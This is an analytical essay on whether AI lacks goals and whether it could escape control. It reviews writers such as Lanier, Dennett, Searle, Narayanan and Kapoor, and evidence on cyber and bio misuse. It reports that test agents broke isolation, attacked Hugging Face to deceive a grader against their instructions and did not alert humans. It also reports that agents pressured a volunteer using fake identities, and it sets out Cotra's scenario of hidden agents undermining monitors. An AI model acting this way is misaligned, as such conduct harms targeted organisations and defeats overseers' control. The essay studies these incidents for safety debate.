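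Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who works at Microsoft, sees this sort of mistake as the main danger. He published "There Is No A.I." in the New Yorker in April 2023. A few months earlier, in *Oy, A.I*, an article for Tablet, Lanier (2023) had called AI "a mystification" that hides a new kind of social collaboration. In his view, a language model is a mash-up of things people have written, and they should think of it as a way of working with one another.

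He doesn't claim to prove that machines lack minds. In an interview with UnHerd about the New Yorker essay, he said that believing in anyone else's inner experience is a matter of faith. He recommends placing that faith in people because he thinks this makes them safer. He also points out a flaw in the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person. The judge may fail because the computer has become more intelligent or because the judge has become more stupid.

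Lanier accepts a larger harm than Floridi or Farrell and colleagues do. "I think we could confuse ourselves into extinction with our own code," he told UnHerd, though he thinks people would first have to believe too much in the software's intelligence. He compared AI to the flight-control software involved in two Boeing 737 Max crashes that killed hundreds of people. He blamed the crashes on how Boeing sold and documented the software and trained pilots to use it, and thought the software itself was probably useful.

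The Boeing comparison is good evidence that poor training and missing information can make software deadly. It is weaker evidence for Lanier's worry, because nobody thought the Boeing software was an alien intelligence. He also doesn't explain how confusion could kill everyone rather than hundreds of people. His most specific fear about war is that China might use TikTok data on the morning of an invasion of Taiwan. That would be deliberate manipulation, and it wouldn't require anyone to overestimate AI.

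Of these writers, Lanier links the harm most closely to the denial of machine minds, since he thinks accepting that AI has no mind would help prevent the harm. He thought the 2023 letter calling for a pause still treated AI as an alien entity, which nobody would know how to regulate, so he didn't sign it. He would rather trace a model's output to the people whose work it used, and pay them when their contribution was important. Tracing could explain why a chatbot suddenly started talking like a soap opera character, but it would do much less to stop an army from trusting a chatbot too much.

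His view still has admirers. In *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*, Boran (2026) wrote in July that those ideas had become more prescient with age.

### Counterfeit people

In his 2023 Atlantic essay "The Problem With Counterfeit People", the philosopher Daniel Dennett also warned that AI lets anyone create digital people who can pass for real ones online. He called them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history", capable of destroying economies and "human freedom itself" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Dennett on AI*). He wanted governments to outlaw both creating counterfeit people and passing them off as real, much as they do with counterfeit money.

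Wadler (2023), in *The Problem with Counterfeit People*, quotes the central argument that democracy depends on the informed consent of the people it governs. On this argument, powerful people, companies and governments can use counterfeit people to control everyone else's attention and exploit their fears until they acquiesce to their "own subjugation". The argument depends on how well machines can persuade people, which experiments can test.

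Dennett said this risked "destroying our civilization", so he accepted a risk worse than ordinary systemic harm. A ruined economy could be a catastrophe. A loss of freedom would be existential only if it were permanent, and even then some people would still be in charge. He hoped that new laws would at least postpone the danger and might end it. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, calls the essay alarmist and finds it notable that Dennett was so scathing about the AI community, where he had many fans.

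Dennett was only partly a deflationist, because he spent decades arguing against views like Searle's. His *intentional stance* is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A person playing against a chess program, for instance, does better by assuming that it wants to win and can see an obvious threat to its queen. Dennett thought that if this method reliably predicts a system's behavior, there is no further fact about whether the system *really* has beliefs. He could therefore attribute beliefs and goals to a language model while denying that it was a person.

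*The unimagined preposterousness of counterfeit people* finds it puzzling that Dennett called a chatbot counterfeit when it passes for a person, because he also rejected the idea of philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly like conscious people but aren't conscious. If no test could distinguish a zombie from a person, he saw no sense in saying that only the person was conscious.

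Dennett can probably escape the contradiction, because a zombie would have to behave like a person in every possible situation, whereas he said only that counterfeit people pass as real in many digital environments. A forged banknote can fool a shopkeeper and still fail a bank's inspection. But this defense works only if counterfeit people have flaws that a careful enough inspection could find. If AI systems came to behave like people under every test, Dennett's own theory would give no grounds for calling them counterfeit.

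The political danger would remain even if digital people were real, because a company with a million of them working for it could manipulate voters at least as well as one with a million fakes. But Dennett's proposed ban would be harder to defend, because outlawing the creation of people is much more serious than outlawing fakes.

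## Can a system without goals escape human control?

Searle and Dennett disagreed about whether a machine can really want anything. Their disagreement matters for AI takeover only if a system must want something in order to take over. Searle thought it must, and many people who conclude that AI can't get out of control because it has no mind seem to agree.

### From "no mind" to "no takeover"

Searle claimed that a machine without consciousness has no real motives, and that it would need one to set out on its own to destroy humanity. His argument works only if "motive" means the same thing in both claims. If a motive is a felt desire, it is plausible that an unconscious machine has none, but doubtful that it would need one, since it could presumably carry out every step of a takeover without feeling anything. If having a motive only means steering towards an outcome, the machine plausibly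 would need one, but an unconscious machine can have one. Chess programs steer towards winning, and hardly anyone thinks they are conscious.

The arguments Searle was answering require only that a system have goals in the steering sense. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and he thinks a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal. Omohundro argues that a capable system will tend to resist being switched off, and his argument doesn't assume that the system has feelings. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrates it with a robot whose owner has told it to fetch the coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. AI safety researchers use the term *instrumental convergence* for the general pattern that systems with very different objectives tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones,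 such as staying switched on.

Searle could reply that getting the coffee is the owner's goal, not the robot's, so the robot does nothing "all by itself". That is a reasonable way to use the words, but his conclusion would then remain true even if a machine killed everyone while pursuing a goal its owner gave it, so it gives us little reason to feel safe.

Safety engineers already talk about control without mentioning minds. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) takes a method that engineers developed for systems whose failure can kill people and applies it to AI. The method treats the machines and the people running them as one control structure and looks for ways that structure could lose control. A system without goals, such as a chemical plant, can get out of control in this sense.

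A system that can steer is still far from taking over. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, breaks the argument for existential risk into two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. It describes four ways one of these premises could fail: scientific barriers could stop AI progress, people could ban it, powerful systems could have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, or people could reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

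"Machines have no minds" isn't one of the four reasons on the list, so a critic who rejects takeover also needs one that is. Bender, who says superintelligence is never going to happen, relies on a barrier to progress. Marcus's pause would be a temporary ban. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly rely on people detecting and disabling dangerous systems. Cappelen and colleagues object that these protections have to become more reliable as AI becomes more powerful, and that there are limits to how reliable people can make them. Even a 1% chance of disastrous failure each year would mean about a 63% chance of at least one disaster in a century.

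### Human causes

A deflationist can give a better answer than Searle's without appealing to consciousness. On this view, an agent behaves as it does because of its training and its prompt, so its bad behavior will be narrow. A system that cheats on a test, for example, won't go on to plan a coup. Bad behavior will also be correctable, because developers can change the training, the prompt or the permissions. People are responsible for the results because they made all of these choices.

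The claim about responsibility could be right even if an agent's misbehavior is neither narrow nor correctable. People chose to put lead in gasoline, for example, and removing it took decades. Finding out whether an agent's misbehavior is narrow and correctable requires studying agents that have misbehaved.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some of the safeguards that normally limit hacking and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the outside world. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages anyway, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face and reached private data before the company shut them out.

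These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days.

METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated grader worked, not to get the answers to the test, as early accounts had assumed. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any of their tasks. But their instructions allowed them to use only one specified flaw in each target program, and an estimated 30–40% of the tasks could not be solved that way. The agents expected the grader to check how they had got their answers, so they looked for ways to fool it. When METR had an AI system classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest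 in the grader. OpenAI wasn't running the check, so the agents could have got a perfect score just by handing in their answers.

In their written reasoning, the agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent alerted anyone. The agents worked hard to deceive the automated grader but rarely seemed concerned with hiding from people.

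Words like "expected" and "recognized" needn't imply a mind, since here they describe text that the models wrote as they worked and the actions that followed it. A reader who thinks the text meant nothing to the models can still use it to explain why 700 agents attacked this company rather than another. In the steering sense, the agents had a goal, and they kept pursuing it in a way their instructions had forbidden. The incident is therefore a counterexample to the idea that a system without felt desires can't get out of control. It is much weaker evidence about takeover, because the agents were steering towards a passing grade.

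The behavior was narrow in that it stayed focused on the test, and a few agents held back. One refused to join because the activity was malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access because it considered this manipulative. But more than 90% of the agents that had already been using the message board for some hours joined. About 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that, as far as METR could tell, nobody had designed to misbehave. The rest ran on OpenAI's publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol.

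The evidence that it was easily correctable is weaker. In early July, before the attack, OpenAI discovered agents misusing one of its internal systems. It paused some tests, dealt with the weakness that had given the agents administrator access, wiped their messages and restarted on July 7. By the next day, new agents were exchanging messages again. Locking the agents out of Hugging Face did work, but it didn't change the agents themselves.

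METR's investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. Three people had six days to review far more transcripts than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them. METR acknowledges that the model made mistakes and that its analysis might have been too favorable to the agents, some of which were copies of the same model.

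### Rival explanations

OpenAI (2026) announced the break-in on July 21, calling it a "security incident during model evaluation". Gebru and LeCun gave a similar explanation, both blaming OpenAI's poor isolation of the tests. Plenty of evidence supports this explanation. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's own technical report described several warning signs that the company had missed or failed to act on, including agents breaking out of their test environments.

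Others see a failure of alignment. Better isolation would have stopped the agents, but its absence doesn't explain why they attacked a company that their instructions gave them no permission to touch. The two explanations are compatible, but they suggest different fixes. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Isolation also has a practical limit, because developers can cut agents off from the internet during tests, but customers pay for agents that can use it.

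Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, draws the most alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She writes that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within about six months, leading agents will probably be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company. Such agents could recruit newer models, weaken the systems meant to catch them, and gradually take over the company's research. If governments and armies depended on those models by then, the agents might seize power by force.

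Her percentage is an impression, since there is no scale for measuring how close a takeover is. Her scenario also requires companies and governments to keep handing work to agents that they can't properly monitor. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* notes that skeptics used to talk about "magically" getting billions of dollars of computing power, which companies then obtained by ordinary methods. That isn't evidence that every step in her scenario will succeed, but it is a good reason for critics to say exactly which step would fail rather than say that the steps need magic.

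The security technologist Bruce Schneier compares AI agents to genies, which grant wishes in ways the wisher never intended. In August, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, he wrote about separate incidents at the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had run one hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent invented fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting harmful code, but the volunteer refused. Schneier concluded from the institute's published prompt that the models had "found loopholes in the rules" without breaking any.

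This explanation allows critics to worry about agents without attributing minds to them, and it suggests that people should write better instructions. It fits the British incidents better than the American one at OpenAI, where the instructions did rule out the agents' approach and many of the agents noted this before carrying on.

### Marketing and category errors

Casey Newton, who edits the technology newsletter Platformer, received different explanations when he posted about the incident on the social network Bluesky. In his July Platformer article, *A big week for AI denialism*, he reports three of them and criticizes them all. He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

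Some users said the attack was a marketing stunt to make OpenAI's models look powerful. Newton calls this ridiculous, because OpenAI lost control of its models, failed to notice for days and ended up dealing with the police. Hugging Face also detected and announced the intrusion before learning that OpenAI was responsible, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, which counts against a stunt. Newton allows that OpenAI might gain something from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' ability, but he doubts that the gain would outweigh the danger of an uncontrollable model that could break into more companies.

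Others said that finding intent in a statistical process was a category error. One told Newton that "the only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action". Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, similarly told NPR that people had decided to switch off the safeguards and that the system "followed specific instructions based on the prompt". Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, also told NPR that the attack was "almost entirely self-directed".

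METR's later findings support Cools's claim about the safeguards but not the one about the prompt. If the prompt contained the only intent in the system, the agents acted against it. A critic who won't attribute intentions to machines can accept this description but still has a serious problem to explain.

Another user pointed out that the model wasn't sentient and had learned from "Reddit hacker stories and sci-fi". Newton thinks this is irrelevant, because a company whose data an AI is stealing has little reason to care where the AI learned to do it. He argues that if training on science fiction can lead an AI to act it out, people should be more worried. He thinks all three explanations encourage people to stop thinking about AI.

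That is fair to the people he quotes, but they are social network users and easier to answer than the main critics. Gebru uses her comparison with a collapsed bridge to direct attention to the engineers, not to stop people thinking. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, likewise objects to "panic over rogue synthetic minds" because such language misdirects public concern, and wants better regulation.

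The most developed version of the category-error argument is by Ken Archer, a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, who studies AI alignment at Oxford. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) argues that the idea of a rogue AI is contradictory, because the AI is supposed to be generally intelligent yet unable to see that carrying out a command literally would be absurd. Archer and Suhendra say that language models can't step back and ask whether plans that keep failing made sense, as a person can, because they are "plot extenders", which carry on whatever story their context has started. They conclude that a model that seems to go rogue has reached the limit of its generality.

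The transcripts partly support Archer and Suhendra. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist, and a person might have stopped to wonder whether it was worth it. But some agents did question the plan, and a few withdrew, which is hard to explain if models can never question what they are doing. The argument also gives more reason to think that these systems lack something than to think that they are safe. A system that can break into a company but can't reconsider a plan that has become absurd is close to what people who fear rogue AI have in mind. Archer and Suhendra accept that AI poses real risks and object mostly to the word "rogue".

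### Narayanan and Kapoor reconsider

The most substantial response by deflationists came on September 14. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a middle ground between cybersecurity experts, who mostly blamed negligence, and AI safety researchers, who mostly saw an alignment crisis. They agree with the security experts that OpenAI's protections were inadequate and that known methods would have prevented the attack. But they deny that companies can simply apply "30-year-old security methods" to agents. They think controlling AI agents is still an unsolved problem, and that control will keep up with AI's capabilities only if people invest in it.

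This is a change of tone from their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they wrote that staying in control would require neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs, and from their later guide, where they wrote that it didn't seem particularly hard. They haven't contradicted themselves, because control could require more research without requiring a breakthrough. They are now "cautiously optimistic", provided the investment happens.

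They concede three mistakes. They paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing a model. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. And they underestimated how quickly models could improve at particular skills, such as hacking, because they underplayed how uneven AI progress is.

The concession about testing exposes a gap in the critics' original argument. They had expected slow adoption to give people time, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly running on a model that no customer had used. The concession about companies is more serious, because much of their case against catastrophic misalignment assumed that companies would test systems carefully, limit their permissions and withdraw them when they failed. OpenAI, one of the richest and most experienced developers, didn't do enough of this. The critics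 now want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how the companies govern themselves.

Kapoor and Narayanan also think much of their framework has held up, above all what they call the continuity hypothesis, their expectation that dangerous behavior would appear gradually, with small failures before large ones. The agents' behavior became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and "incompetent at hiding their traces". The public reaction was fierce, and Kapoor and Narayanan credit the safety community with keeping up the pressure.

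The incident fits this hypothesis, but early warnings help only if somebody acts on them, and OpenAI had already missed several. Another reason for caution is that the agents were bad at hiding from people partly because they were hardly trying. Cotra thinks they could easily have been more secretive if they had focused on human investigators instead of the grader, and she doubts that the next warning will be so clear.

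Kapoor and Narayanan still disagree with the safety community about what makes a rogue agent dangerous. They say the community treats rogue agents as catastrophic in themselves, because it assumes that an endless list of dangers follows once such agents exist. They would rather identify the dangers and defend against each one. They consider cyberattacks urgent because agents can carry them out by themselves, and think it plausible that AI will soon give attackers the advantage over defenders. They also want specific defenses against biological risks and military AI. They expect extra money to achieve more if it is spent on control rather than alignment.

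This approach has real strengths. An agent that has escaped still needs some way to hurt people, and a hospital with secure computers is safer from criminals as well as from agents. It is also easier to tell whether a hospital has fixed its software than whether a model has good goals. But the approach depends on identifying the right dangers in advance. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the speed of progress in hacking surprised them, and the next surprise could be in an area where nobody has prepared a defense. Cotra's scenario is a particular problem for the approach, because agents that quietly controlled an AI company could undermine the other defenses. Kapoor and Narayanan could add that danger to the ones they plan for and design protections against it. They and the safety community would then disagree mainly about how many dangers need defenses.

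### Whether seeing AI as a tool predicts calm

If the argument so far is right, what people think about machine goals should be a rather poor guide to what they think about catastrophe. Some evidence comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), which surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students, about 10% of those invited, and found two clusters of opinion. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals or drives of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and to think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

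Many respondents to Field's survey saw AI as a tool but still thought catastrophic risks deserved concern. 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% must have agreed with both. Field describes the beliefs in each cluster as strongly correlated, but the survey counted any statistically significant correlation of 0.25 or more, and a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in answers.

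The averages for different professions point to the off switch. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

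Safety researchers' answers differed from the other experts' by less than one point on goals, but by at least 1.4 points on turning AI off and 1.7 on catastrophe. This suggests that the experts disagree more about whether humans can control AI than about whether AI has goals. The evidence is tentative because the sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship program that funded the survey.

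Field thinks some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Of the respondents who knew the idea of instrumental convergence well, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who are already worried about AI are more likely to read about it, and when Field gave respondents a short passage on AI safety, their opinions hardly changed. The question about goals was also ambiguous, because someone who thinks an AI will steer but never want anything could reasonably have answered either way. Everyone answered before the attack on Hugging Face, which could have changed their minds about the off switch.

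### What would change minds

Searle thought a machine's behavior was irrelevant to whether it had motives, so nothing a machine did could have changed his mind. The other deflationists have made claims that we can test against events.

Gebru, LeCun and the security experts say that proper isolation would have contained the agents. They would have to reconsider if agents escaped from a company that had competently applied every known precaution. The claim that misbehavior is narrow would look much weaker if agents doing ordinary office tasks, unrelated to any hacking test, began getting around their instructions on a similar scale. The most damaging discovery for Kapoor and Narayanan's position would be a serious failure with no smaller ones before it, or a hidden group of agents that had operated inside a company for months.

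People who fear takeover should also be able to say what would reassure them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants outside researchers to answer after such incidents: whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably fix the cause. Suppose OpenAI traced the attack to one part of its training and changed it, and several generations of more capable models then stayed within their instructions even when they could easily have escaped. That would be good evidence that misalignment is an ordinary engineering fault, as deflationists say.

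Cotra's forecast can be checked around the end of February 2027. If agents still can't set up a hidden operation by then, she overestimated the speed of progress. Testing whether they can is easier than showing that no such operation exists, because a successful one would be hard to find. A search that found nothing would be much stronger evidence that none exists if the investigators had first hidden some harmless agents and checked that the search could find them.

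## Would misuse reach catastrophic scale?

Misuse raises none of these problems about goals, because the attacker supplies the motive. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says in terms any deflationist could accept that AI is unlikely to change what hostile people want, but highly likely to let them work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale.

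Deflationists disagree about how bad misuse could get. Marcus counts AI-made pathogens and the destruction of critical infrastructure as catastrophic risks, while Narayanan and Kapoor think a society that prepares can keep such attacks from becoming catastrophic. LeCun was even less alarmed about Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability worried governments in April 2026. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, he called the reaction "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results. If he is right, misuse is still a concern, because many more people can get hold of a cheap model.

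### Attackers and defenders with the same tool

The offense-defense balance describes whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. A program that finds software flaws can help a criminal break in, but it can also help the software's owner fix them. An attacker needs only one flaw that the owner has missed, though the owner can read the code and test it for months without having to hide.

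Slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from misuse, so Narayanan and Kapoor rely instead on defenses outside the model. In their phishing example, the model lacks the context to distinguish a marketing email from a fraudulent one. Developers could give it more information about its users so that it could infer their intentions, but this would put a great deal of personal data at risk. An email filter doesn't need that information because it examines the incoming message, regardless of who or what wrote it.

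*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) offers automated bug-finding tools as a precedent. Fuzzers and similar tools have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years, and anyone could download them. They became mainly defensive because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet's earlier transitions were painful and that, for a brief period, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

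The precedent applies better to finding flaws than to exploiting them. A fuzzer might find an input that crashes a program, but someone with skill then has to work out whether the crash is useful, break in, and get from that computer to a more important one. The need for skilled people used to limit the number of serious attacks, but agents can now do much of this work.

### Resilience against nonproliferation

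Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred policy is resilience. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute divides resilience policies into four kinds:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press
- building up knowledge and expertise, for instance by funding research on AI risks and hiring technical staff in government
- creating defenses that help whatever AI becomes, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers
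- making AI widely available, for instance by encouraging open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify

They admit that wide availability could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they recommend wide availability cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course.

The alternative, nonproliferation, would use export controls, licenses or bans on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments couldn't enforce it for long, because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of training a given model keeps falling. They also think it creates single points of failure. If thousands of businesses depended on a few permitted models, a flaw in one would expose every business that used it, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread in the 2000s. A country that relied on keeping a model secret would have few other defenses if the model leaked.

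They accept that the danger from biological weapons is real and that terrorists will probably find some use for language models. But they say this doesn't make bioterrorism an AI risk "any more than it is an internet risk", because information about bioweapons is already online. Restrictions on dangerous materials work the same way wherever a terrorist got the instructions.

This is persuasive as advice about defenses. A company screening orders for genetic material doesn't need to know whether a chatbot helped the customer. But we can't infer the size of the danger from this claim. If AI multiplied the number of people able to make a pathogen by a hundred, the same screening would have to stop many more attempts. The comparison with the internet also holds only if AI just supplies information. A model that could explain to a beginner why an experiment had failed would be providing something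 closer to training.

### Thompson's objection

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view of jobs and growth but is much more worried than they are about danger. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) praised their 2025 essay and then asked, "But what if it's wrong?" As Kapoor and Narayanan restate his objection, AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies because it develops abilities that even its developers don't anticipate. He points to hacking and biology, and expects AI to become dangerous quickly in many other areas. He thinks this compels governments to make "extraordinary regulations" that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

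Kapoor and Narayanan reply that he doesn't say what would count as extraordinary. They propose three marks:

- The intervention is precautionary, so it restricts people because of harm that someone expects, without clear evidence that the harm will occur.
- It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses normal government, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

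The more of the three marks an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. They regard voluntary testing before a model's release as mild, and think it could give defenders time to prepare. Licenses that let a government decide which models a company may release would be much more extraordinary, and they fear such powers would keep growing. Nuclear nonproliferation required inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although enriched uranium is hard to get, and AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck.

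They also cite the US government's attempts to restrict encryption, including a criminal investigation of a programmer who released encryption software. Courts and later administrations lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The case is a good warning that governments can underestimate a technology's benefits, but it is a weaker precedent for biology, because encryption software never gave one person the means to start a pandemic.

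Their reply leaves part of Thompson's objection unanswered. If a new ability surprises its own developers, nobody will have built a defense against that danger. Spare hospital capacity and good backups help against surprises, but they take years to build. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government is bad at this kind of patient, coordinated policymaking. They still prefer it to restricting access, which they think would gain a few months at most.

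In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found that the best open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper. A long simulated attack cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's models and an estimated $1.19 with a somewhat weaker model from DeepSeek.

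This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that restrictions can't keep a capability scarce for long. But AISI considers those months valuable because defenders can use the best closed models to prepare before everyone else has similar ones. And once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't withdraw them. Temporarily limiting access can therefore be part of resilience, and it most helps the organizations that are slowest to fix their software.

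### Evidence on cyberattack

Criminals were already using AI agents in 2025. SmarterArticles' *No Attacker, No Provider* (2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed that August, in which one person used the company's coding agent to extort 17 organizations over about three months. The crime was serious, with some ransom demands exceeding $500,000, but it was far from catastrophic.

AISI's tests show how much more capable the models have become since then. AISI builds simulated networks and measures how far a model can get without human help. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and "Cooling Tower" involves industrial equipment. The hardest, "Zero Energy", has stronger security, and its designers didn't plant a way in.

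| Results published | Model | Simulated network | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

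AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the April results and also contradicts LeCun's remark about smaller models. Mythos was the first model to finish The Last Ones, and the next best model completed only half of the steps on average. The previous November, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, found that the newest models had substantially exceeded both trends.

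Attackers can also make up for some lack of skill by buying more computing power. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models and found that each got further with more computing power, with no sign of a limit.

The December result is the best evidence for Marcus's alarm. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. If real networks were as easy to hack, an attacker could attempt 10,000 of them for $500,000.

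Real networks may well be harder to attack. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The result is therefore most relevant to networks that nobody watches closely, of which there are many. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that many schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended. Steve Blank's *Anthropic Mythos* (2026) argues that improvements at the largest organizations won't reach the rest, which will remain unpatched for years.

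Defenders have had successes too. AISI spent two weeks using leading models to search its own research platform and found a mistake that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. In October, researchers using GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and arranged a fix before announcing it. But *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that the news got out more than six hours early. One software supplier heard only that something was coming in PHP and found the flaw independently the same night. Attackers with the same hint might have done so too.

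The best evidence for resilience is Martin's (2026) report, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June while nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view that defenders can adapt, but it could also mean that criminals hadn't yet obtained the best models. The same article reported a September warning from Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders. In November the NCSC's *Cyber chief* predicted AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in Britain within two years. After the Zero Energy result, the agency told organizations to reassess their resilience immediately, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

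That month also saw a series of failures that looked like an attack. A fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded every flight in the United States, and several banks, Microsoft and Apple had outages within days of each other. Thompson (2026), in *Why Everything Is Suddenly Breaking All at Once*, mostly blamed companies that had rushed to install security patches. The cybersecurity expert Nicole Perlroth told him that people using AI were finding three times as many flaws as a year earlier, and that attackers began exploiting a flaw, on average, seven days before its patch came out. Adam Segal, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real Reason Why Everything Seems to Be Crashing*, also thought rushed fixes had broken systems. But Schneier (2026), in *Recent Outages Have Economic Causes*, called the failures unrelated and saw no sign that AI had caused them.

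None of them blamed an attacker. If Thompson and Segal are right, though, advocates of resilience need to account for the risk of fast patching. A hospital that hurries to patch because delay would expose it to criminals may shut down its own computers.

A catastrophe, in the sense used here, would require many essential services to fail together and stay down until people ran out of things like clean water or medicine. A break-in at one organization, such as a hospital, falls short of this because engineers usually restore the damaged systems, and other hospitals can take patients in the meantime. One obstacle to a catastrophe is the difficulty of attacking many places at once, which cheap agents reduce. AISI's tests show that this obstacle has become smaller, but they don't measure how long the damage would last, so they don't show that a catastrophe is likely.

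In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that restricting automated bug-finding would be counterproductive "unless this offense-defense balance changes". By September 2026 they thought such a change was plausible, though they still wanted to help defenders rather than restrict models. If the balance does change, they can no longer argue that restrictions would mostly hurt defenders and will have to rely on their claim that restrictions don't work for long.

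### Evidence on biological weapons

Language models answer difficult questions about biology, but a terrorist would also need to do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 77 beginners had a language model and 76 others had only the internet. Four people with a model (5.2%) completed a core sequence of laboratory tasks used in producing viruses, compared with five people without one (6.6%).

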